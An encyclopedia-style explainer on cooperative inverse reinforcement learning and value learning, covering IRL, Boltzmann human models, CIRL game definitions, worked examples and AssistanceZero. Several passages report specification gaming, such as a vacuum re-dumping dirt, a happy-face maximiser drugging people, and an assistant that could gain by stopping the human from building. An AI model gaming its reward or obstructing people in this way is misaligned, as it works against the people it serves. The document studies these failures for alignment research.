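# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of extracting a reusable statement of human goals

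## Inferring goals from behaviour

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that has to help a person without initially knowing what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The model belongs to value learning, a line of artificial intelligence research in which machines learn human goals from evidence, because people cannot write down everything they want. Researchers disagree about what to do with a goal once a machine has inferred it. Some would leave it inside the system that acts on it, while others want to extract it as an explicit statement that people could read and give to a different system.

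### Goals that nobody can write down

Hand-written goals go wrong even for simple appliances. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. It earns the most by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The order "Have coffee on the table by seven" has the same weakness, since it doesn't mention the noise of the grinder or the baby asleep next door.

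*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why Soares expects adding the missing conditions to fail. His example is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then build a powerful system that brings about as many of them as it can. Soares points out that the system would get the highest count by making masses of cheap animatronic figures. If the designers forbid the figures, the system might drug people instead, and if they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each patch blocks one method but leaves the system maximising the same count. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. The argument applies most strongly to a system that searches very widely for high scores, but modest searches can also surprise people. Soares cites a genetic algorithm that,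 when set to design an oscillating circuit, used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed leaving the machine's goal open. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. In Dewey's design, as the LessWrong wiki summarises it, the machine assigns a probability to each of a pool of candidate utility functions. It revises these probabilities as it interacts with the world, and it picks the action with the highest expected value across the whole pool. The designers no longer need to know the goal, but they do need to tell the machine what counts as evidence about it, and much of the later difficulty comes from that requirement.

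In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) likens value learning to the way children learn values. Soares prefers to compare it to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write the rule by hand but a trainable system can learn it. He also warns that a machine could work out what its designers intended without being motivated to do it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Value learning therefore has two parts, goal inference (working out what someone wants) and goal pursuit (acting to bring it about), and success at the first does not guarantee the second.

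One way to give a machine evidence about human goals is to label outcomes as good or bad and train it on the labels. Soares doubts that people would label the right things. Someone assembling examples of happy and suffering people could easily forget to include an animatronic figure with a low rating. The machine could ask about gaps, but it might ask many questions about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns, before asking whether brains matter. A machine with a good model of people would already have the answer. This is a reason to study people instead of labels, and their behaviour is the most plentiful evidence about them.

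### The kitchen as a decision problem

A household robot stands in a kitchen each morning while a person makes herself a drink. Researchers usually describe such a scene as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (the kettle is cold, the cup is empty), actions (switch on the kettle, open the coffee tin) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, when she switches on the kettle, it nearly always boils, but occasionally the fuse trips. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

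An MDP also has a reward function, a rule that gives every situation or action a number for how good it is. For this person, a cup of coffee might score 2 and a cup of tea 1. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "if the water has boiled and the cup is empty, pour". The robot can see the kettle and the cup but not the reward function, so it has a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the reward functions the person might have. On its first morning, the belief might be 50 per cent that she prefers coffee and 50 per cent that she prefers tea.

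The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* presents a theorem that a single real number can measure how much a rational agent values an outcome, even though reducing everything a person cares about to one number looks crude. These numbers combine with probabilities to rank uncertain prospects. The theorem covers only rational agents, which people may not be.

### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

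Ng and Russell's reason for inferring the reward function instead of copying behaviour is that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Alexander, 2018, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient). For example, the policy "press the left-hand button, then wait four minutes" fails on a different coffee machine, but a robot that has learned "a hot cup of coffee is good" can make a new plan.

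The inference goes in four steps.

1. The robot records which action the person took in which state.
2. It adopts a human model, an assumption about how a person's goals produce her behaviour, mistakes included.
3. For each candidate reward function, it computes what each available action would be worth to someone with that reward function, later consequences included. Opening the coffee tin earns nothing in itself. Its value comes from the cup of coffee five minutes later.
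4. It computes how probable the recorded actions would be under each candidate, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that make them probable.

More than one candidate usually survives, since several goals can explain the same behaviour.

Step two matters more than it may seem to. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Under that assumption one cup of tea, which she made because she picked up the wrong tin, would rule out a preference for coffee for good. The field soon moved to a noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational after the formula in physics that it borrows. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its value), so that

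P(choice) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over every choice open to her

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that she takes the best option approaches 1. In between she makes mistakes, but the worse a mistake would be for her, the less likely she is to make it.

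In the kitchen example, suppose a coffee lover values coffee at 2 and tea at 1, a tea lover has the reverse values, and β is 1. The coffee lover makes coffee 73 per cent of the time. A robot that starts at even odds between the two types and sees the person make one coffee raises its probability that she is a coffee lover to 73 per cent. Three coffees in a row raise it to 95 per cent. If the robot assumed β = 0, meaning that people choose at random, it would stay at 50 per cent, because random behaviour carries no information about goals.

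If she picks up the wrong tin on the first morning, the robot's belief that she prefers coffee drops to 27 per cent with β at 1, which a few more mornings will correct. With β at 10, it drops to about one in 22,000. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also compared learners in small simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. One learner assumed that β was 1. Another first estimated β from a calibration phase, in which the simulated person gave feedback about a reward function that the learner already knew. When the person erred often, the second learner inferred the reward far better than the first, and about as well as a learner with the true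 β. Guessing β too low did much less harm than guessing it too high, so they advise designers without a good estimate to err on the low side.

In the same experiments, demonstrations taught the learner more than comparisons between two options when β was high but less when it was low, so β affected which evidence was worth collecting. For example, asking a sleepy person whether she wants coffee or tea can reveal more than watching her try to make one. Fitting β also helped when the errors were systematic biases and when the feedback came from real people in a user study. These results are encouraging for so simple a model, but calibration works because the experimenters choose the goal and tell the person to pursue it, which they cannot do with the goals she already has. Her choices alone do not determine β either, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.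 The formula contains only the product of β and value, so doubling every value and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged.

This human model was first used with robots and is still in use. Developers now commonly train a reward model on people's comparisons between outputs, then use it to train a neural network by reinforcement learning. They usually model these comparisons with the Boltzmann formula, leaving β at 1. The survey describes one early variant in which the person is assumed to follow the formula 90 per cent of the time and answer at random otherwise.

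### Two faults in watching and copying

The simplest way to use IRL would be for a robot to watch a person, infer their reward function and act on it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed CIRL to fix two problems with this approach.

The first problem is that the robot might want the coffee for itself. It sees a person head for the coffee tin every morning, infers that drinking coffee is good, and adopts that goal along with her others. She wanted a robot that would make coffee for her, but this one competes with her for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this easy to fix. The robot should have one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and what it learns about her should only make it better at that.

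The second fault of IRL is more fundamental. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states the two assumptions behind it, that the robot watches passively and that the human acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. But a person who makes coffee as quickly as possible leaves out much of what the robot needs to learn. She never opens the cupboard with the spare beans, because the tin is full, and she never shows what to do about a pot that someone has left on the hot plate. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would slow down and explain. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make an undrinkable first cup. Ordinary IRL doesn't allow for this teaching and experimenting. CIRL does, because it treats the task as a game in which both the person and the robot act and both receive the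 person's reward, though only she knows what it is.

### How much of a person to learn

So far the robot has learned that she prefers coffee, but not why. A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something she wants only as a means. Opening the tin is plainly instrumental, but the coffee could be either. She may love the taste, or she may need to stay awake through a nine o'clock meeting and not care what keeps her awake. On an ordinary morning she would behave the same way in either case. But when the shop has only decaf, the robot should buy it if she wants the taste, and look for another source of caffeine if she wants to stay awake.

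*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a range in how far up this chain a machine might try to go. Narrow value learning infers the subgoals and instrumental values that a person has in a task, such as fixing an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or making coffee by seven without waking the baby. Ambitious value learning aims to infer her preferences over very long-term outcomes, in enough depth that the machine could go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a reason to attempt this, which is that a system that maximised a correct account of what people care about could do better for them than they could do for themselves. The essay treats ambitious value learning only as a way to define good behaviour, and it assumes unlimited computing power and access to any data, including the reactions of people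 in simulated worlds with false memories.

The ambitious version may be trying to learn something that doesn't exist. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* doubts that there is a unified "what I want" behind many of these answers. The narrow version looks achievable, but it may not be enough for machines whose long-term plans are much better than human ones. The essay argues in reply that some instrumental goals are both clear and far-reaching. People want to stay in effective control of their AI systems and to understand better what they want, and a machine that learned those two goals could leave the hard questions to them. The essay acknowledges that the machine would still need a sound concept of "meaningful control".

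A robot that makes one person's coffee can use what it has learned without anyone writing the goal down, but the ambitious version aims to produce an explicit statement of the goal. The retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a plan that people discussed in the early to mid 2010s and recognised as naive even then: run IRL over a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it. The plan depends on recovering the correct reward function, and good behaviour doesn't prove that this has happened. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Similarly,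 a robot could make one person's coffee perfectly for years using a reward function that would fail in another kitchen. Even if a machine has worked out what a person wants, the question remains whether anyone can extract that goal in a form that can be used elsewhere.

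## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a robot, who share a reward function. Only the person knows that function, so the robot has to learn her goal while it helps her, and she has a reason to make her goal easy to learn.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

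- S is the set of states, such as "the water has boiled and both cups are empty".
- AH and AR are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aH, aR) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ fixes one reward function, and θ stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, aH, aR; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
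- P0(s, θ) is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value.

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn from P0. Both players know this prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. Both receive the reward, but the robot's policy takes only past states and actions as input. The robot therefore can't learn the goal by trying actions and observing the reward, so everything it learns about θ comes from the human's behaviour.

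A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, aH₀, aR₀; θ) + γ R(s₁, aH₁, aR₁; θ) + γ² R(s₂, aH₂, aR₂; θ) + …

The sum of rewards in CIRL doesn't directly reward teaching or learning. The human teaches and the robot asks questions only when doing so leads to more reward later. In CIRL's closest predecessor, the hidden-goal MDP, a robot also helps a person whose goal it can't see, but the model treats the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the person as a decision-maker, because only a decision-maker can have a reason to teach.

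The robot updates its belief b by Bayes' rule. After it sees the human take action aH in state s, its new probability for each θ is

new b(θ) = b(θ) × P(aH | s, θ) / sum over every θ′ in Θ of b(θ′) × P(aH | s, θ′)

The human model gives P(aH | s, θ), the probability that a human with goal θ would take action aH in state s. Ordinary IRL fixes this model in advance. In CIRL, the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions, so the two policies have to fit each other.

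### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the 2016 paper shows how the best demonstration can differ from the best performance. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot starts with a uniform prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

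Because the robot will get no further evidence after the person's move, it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. Suppose it knows that she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If she does, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. Making 50 of each is the best choice only when the mean lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

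Now let θ be 0.49, so that the person slightly prefers staples. If she simply acts on her preference, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of a mixed pair worth 1. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its mean estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 ≈ 46.9.

She does better by making one of each. The robot expects a mixed pair only from someone who is exactly indifferent, so it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The total is 1 + 50 = 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's batch. If the robot already knew θ, the total would be only 51.02.

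The same comparison gives the full range of θ in which she should teach. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips lead to 92θ, and a mixed pair leads to 51. The mixed pair beats two staples when

51 > 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ > 41/92, or about 0.446

and it beats two paperclips when

51 > 92θ, that is, when θ < 51/92, or about 0.554.

Even when the robot knows that she follows this rule, its best response to a mixed pair is still a mixed batch, because the mean of its belief is still 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A person acting purely on preference would make a mixed pair only at exactly θ = 0.5.

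Averaged over the uniform prior, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is largest near θ = 0.5, where the total rises from 46 to 51. The example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal. How much teaching matters in a given task depends on how often the same action is best for different goals.

### Demonstrations that teach

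The 2016 paper also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a robot across a grid while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and θ was the list of weights. Each feature measured closeness to a known point on the map. The robot inferred θ with a standard IRL algorithm that assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator.

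Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible during the first half, which usually meant going straight to the best square and staying there. The instructive demonstrator chose a path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot expects to see from someone with goal θ. The first term is the reward for the path, the second is a penalty for misleading the robot, and η sets the balance between them. On a map with two good areas, the instructive path visited both, while the expert path showed the robot only one.

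The experiments used 500 random values of θ for each condition and measured the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ (its regret), the difference between the paths that the two reward functions would produce, and the distance between the reward functions themselves. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001). In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't tell apart the many goals that predicted the same path. The human in these experiments was an algorithm that knew how the robot would learn, so the results show how much a well-informed teacher can convey, but not that people teach this way.

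### One coordinator and many decision rules

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because each player has to reason about the other. The general problem, in which several agents share a reward but see different things, is called a decentralised partially observed Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The running time of general algorithms for it grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

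CIRL is easier to solve because the only difference in the players' information is that the human knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to treat the game as a problem for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step it tells the robot what to do and gives the human a decision rule, such as "if you want coffee, open the tin; if you want tea, open the caddy". The human follows the part of the rule that matches her goal, and the coordinator uses her action to update its belief about θ.

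The problem now has one decision-maker who can't see part of the state, which makes it an ordinary partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). Each hidden state pairs a world state with a reward parameter, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them, the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, and the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

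The cost lies in the number of decision rules. A rule assigns one of the human's actions to every possible goal, so the coordinator chooses at each step among

|AH|^|Θ| × |AR|

combinations. With four actions for each player and two possible goals, that is 64. With ten possible goals it is more than four million, and exact POMDP algorithms take time that grows exponentially in this number.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that the coordinator does not have to search through the rules. A planner normally works backwards from the end of the game. By the time it considers a given step, it already has candidate plans for how the robot will respond to each action that the human might take. The human knows θ, so for each θ the planner can calculate what each of her actions would lead to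 and assume that she takes the best one. If V is the value of a robot plan that starts with aR, the calculation is

V(plan; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × max over aH of [ sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, aH, aR) × V(rest of the plan after aH; s′, θ) ]

The "max over aH" replaces the search through decision rules, so the planner chooses among only |AR| actions at each step. Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal solution. This reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of |AH|^|Θ|.

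They tested the change on a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare ingredients for a recipe that only the human knows. With two ingredients and two recipes, the old method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07 seconds. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds, making the new method about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. The same idea improved approximate planners, which solved games with up to about 10^10 states.

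The change also removed the unrealistic assumption that the human always chooses her best action. The 2016 reduction gives the robot an optimal policy only if that assumption holds. In the 2018 version, the planner can replace the maximum over her actions with an average weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This works with any human model in which her choices depend on what the actions are worth to her, such as the Boltzmann model.

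### Teaching and reading between the lines

A faster planner let Malik and colleagues study optimal play in less trivial games. In one cooking game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot starts by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn picks at random among the ingredients her recipe calls for. If she prepares bread, the robot can't tell which dish she wants, since both contain bread.

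An optimal human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which only the soup contains. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. This would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but the robot infers that she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it makes a sandwich. Researchers call her behaviour pedagogic because she chooses actions for what they convey. They call the robot's interpretation pragmatic because the robot considers why she chose this action over the alternatives, much as a listener does in conversation. A literal robot interprets her actions as if she were working alone.

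In games with three ingredients, the optimal pair always finished the right dish, while the pair that relied on ordinary IRL failed up to half of the time. Malik and colleagues then varied the human's behaviour in games with four recipes. When she taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she made Boltzmann-style mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40 per cent if she was not. These humans were also simulated, but a pilot study with real people found some signs that they teach robots this way. Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

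The human can teach the robot by doing nothing only if both players know what her inaction signals. The 2016 solution is the best that the two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her policy. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when the two policies don't match. In its setting, a robot helps a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. If she uses her actions purely as signals, the pair can learn as well as is possible in principle. But if the robot decodes the signals differently from how she encodes them, the pair can do arbitrarily badly.

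### Games that one signal can settle

Even with the faster method, planning over every belief the robot might hold is too slow for a robot that must respond in real time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which most of that planning is unnecessary because a single action by the human can reveal her goal.

One example is a block-building task with two possible target shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks beside the stack, and the second needs one beside it and one on top. The human places one block, and then the robot places the last one.

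Suppose the human wants the first shape. She can only place her block beside the stack, since a block on top would be wrong. But someone who wanted the second shape and was building alone might also start at the side, and would do so half of the time. If a literal robot begins with probability b that she wants the first shape, then after seeing a block at the side its probability is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

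If b is below 1/3, this is less than one half. The robot decides she probably wants the second shape and places its block on top. If she places her own block on top instead, the robot is certain she wants the second shape and places its block at the side. She gets the wrong shape in both cases and can't prevent it. Making the robot assume a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person can't correct it.

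Their remedy is one round of reasoning about how the other player reasons:

1. A person building alone picks any action that is good for her goal.
2. A literal robot interprets actions as if they came from that person, and responds with some noise.
3. A teaching person anticipates how the literal robot will respond. If she wants the second shape, she puts her block on top, because a block at the side might mislead the robot. If she wants the first shape, she puts it at the side.
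4. A pragmatic robot interprets actions as if they came from the teaching person. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape, whatever it believed beforehand.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that stopping here gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signalling actions and using them loses no reward. They call such games action-separable. Checking whether a game is action-separable, and solving it if it is, takes time proportional to |Θ| × |AH| × |AR|. The paperclips game isn't action-separable because it has infinitely many possible goals but only three human actions, and a person with θ = 0.49 gives up a little reward to teach.

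The certainty in step 4 also depends on the human being very rational. In the example, if the literal robot would probably guess right anyway, a person who wants the second shape has only a slight reason to avoid the side. Someone who makes mistakes may ignore it, so a block at the side is weaker evidence than the pragmatic robot assumes.

Other researchers have objected that pragmatic robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the human is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome whether or not its model of her is accurate. Their own example supports both sides. Suppose only 1 per cent of people want the first shape. A literal robot builds the right shape for the other 99 per cent but can never be persuaded to build the first. A pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who uses the code.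 But if nobody uses it, half of those who want the second shape will start at the side and get the wrong one, so the robot succeeds only about 50 per cent of the time. The choice between the robots depends on whether people will learn the code, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not measure because they tested their method by calculation, not with participants.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

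Most earlier work on assistance games (the broader name for CIRL and its variants) considered only a small number of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about 10^400 possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a human builds a house with help from an assistant that has not seen the plan. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. θ is the complete plan, which gives the block type for every cell. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

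One way to simplify the problem is to fix the human's policy in advance. Finding the assistant's best response to that policy is then a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This gives up part of what distinguishes CIRL, since the simulated human no longer works out how best to teach this particular assistant. The human is again part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal MDP.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), failed even at this version. PPO adjusts a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The best of several variants built about 7 per cent of the house. For some variants, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the human from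 building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search needs to know the reward for each move and what will happen next, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden θ. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave the network four outputs:

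- a probability for each action that the assistant could take next;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of θ, in the form of a probability for each block type in each cell;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search uses the last two to simulate the human's actions and calculate expected rewards over the possible plans. With the same human model that PPO had failed with, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The simulated human needed 158 block actions instead of 200, and the pair finished more of the house than the human did alone.

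The assistant needed a good enough model of human behaviour to work with real people. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly, so the final version combined planning with imitation of five people recorded building houses. The researchers used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as code-completion tools predict what a programmer will type. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

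| Assistant | House completed | Human block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction of the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with human participants. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it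 would remove others like them.

This result is the best evidence so far that a machine can help real people while still learning what they want, in a game too large for exact planning. It doesn't show that assistance games beat the methods behind current chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues left full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs, out of their comparison because it was hard to apply to their game. For example, it is hard to rate a single step to the left as helpful or unhelpful. They propose extending their method to language models but haven't yet done so.

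### How well an efficient algorithm can do

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close its help comes to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantee for efficient learning, though in a simpler game. The game consists of many short rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The preference can change from round to round, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on what the players do. Unlike the robot in the 2016 definition, the assistant sees the reward it receives.

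Even one round of this game has about 30 billion possible policy pairs when the human has ten possible preferences and each player has five actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a panel of buttons. Each button is a human action, and the policy determines what it does. Once the human knows the panel, she presses whichever button gives the best result for her current preference. The remaining problem is to design a good policy for the assistant.

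Each extra useful button helps less when the panel already has many, because another button is more likely to do the same job well enough. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient algorithms for submodular problems can often guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63 per cent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for the human and the assistant that reach this fraction in the long run. Their total shortfall over T rounds, measured against 63 per cent of the reward from the best fixed pair of policies, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new panel through a sequence of actions, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on that rate.

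They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e in every game, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard. The limit concerns the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular kitchen or building game. A practical weakness of the positive result is that the human has to follow an algorithm too. Her algorithm computes a good panel from her past preferences and acts as though the assistant were already using it, while the assistant learns by trial and error. The guarantee also doesn't cover longer tasks in which one preference stays fixed, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for later work.

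### Where θ comes from

In each of these models, the designers chose Θ before the game began. Its elements were numbers between 0 and 1 for the office supplies, recipes in the kitchen, two shapes for the blocks, and grids of block types in Minecraft. The robot's belief is a probability distribution over these elements. The designers know what each element means, so they can find out what the robot has inferred by looking up which ones have high probability. With AssistanceZero, they could print the most likely block for every cell and compare it with the plan. In the office-supplies game, a second machine would need only the mean of the belief to take over the robot's turn.

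The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed is an exception. It learns what to do after each human action by tracking which responses have earned the most, and it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it has received. It can be useful to someone without holding any belief about what she wants (θ), so there is no inferred goal to look up, even though the designers have defined the set of possible goals.

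The designers' list also limits what the robot can learn. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so a robot whose list contains only "she likes coffee" and "she likes tea" will never conclude that she wants to stay awake. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot that follows a person's orders can keep making mistakes, however long it observes her, if its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about.

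AssistanceZero could also train the part of its network that predicts θ on the correct answer, because the simulator drew each plan from a collection of houses and could supply it after every game. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing something similar for language models by collecting written descriptions of tasks, having one language model play a person with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. The designers would again have the goal in writing before the assistant tried to infer it. Nobody has such a text for a real person's terminal goals, and a network that learns about people in some other way may have no output labelled θ.

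## The case for one system that infers and acts

A robot in an assistance game never has to write down the person's goal. Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Rohin Shah, who developed the theory of these games at Berkeley, count this as a strength because they think a machine should keep inferring the goal for as long as it acts on it. While the machine is unsure what someone wants, it has a reason to ask her, wait for her and let her correct it. It loses that reason once it treats the goal as settled, and any mistake in the goal then becomes much harder to fix.

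### What two separate stages lose

Shah and colleagues (2020) made the general argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They use "reward learning" to mean a two-stage design in which the system first collects feedback from a person and fits a reward function to it, then looks for a policy that maximises that function. In an assistance game, a single policy does both jobs as the need arises.

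Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is a restricted kind of assistance game. In reward learning, the person's actions can only convey information, not change the world, and the person must finish communicating before the robot starts the task. A robot without these restrictions can still follow any plan that obeys them, so in principle it can always do at least as well.

One of their examples is a robot that has to bake a pie. The person wants apple, blueberry or cherry filling, but the robot doesn't know which, and she is too busy to answer questions yet. The robot can make the dough now and ask about the filling when she is free. A two-stage robot can't follow this plan because it would have to act, then learn, then act again. It must either guess the filling or wait for her answer before starting. The assistance robot needs no special rule about keeping its options open, because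 dough is useful whatever she answers, while a finished cherry pie is worth little if she wanted apple.

A robot with a single policy for inferring and acting also asks fewer pointless questions. Suppose it knows that the human wants apple pie, but not whether she would put wormy apples in the compost or the rubbish. If it has to finish its questions before it starts, it must ask about worms every time or never. If it can ask during the task, it can wait until it finds a worm. When one batch in five has worms, it asks a fifth as often as a robot that asks every time, and still has the answer whenever it needs it. This only partly answers Soares's worry about a machine that asks about wind patterns before it asks about brains, because the robot judges relevance by the goals it already considers possible.

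Finally, a two-stage robot can't use what people do during the task. If the person comes home and starts rinsing blueberries, she has answered the robot's question about the filling before it asks. If she pushes its arm away from the oven, she has told it something about tomorrow's baking as well as today's. Designers can recover some of this evidence by repeating the learning stage, and the more often they do so, the closer their system comes to an assistance game.

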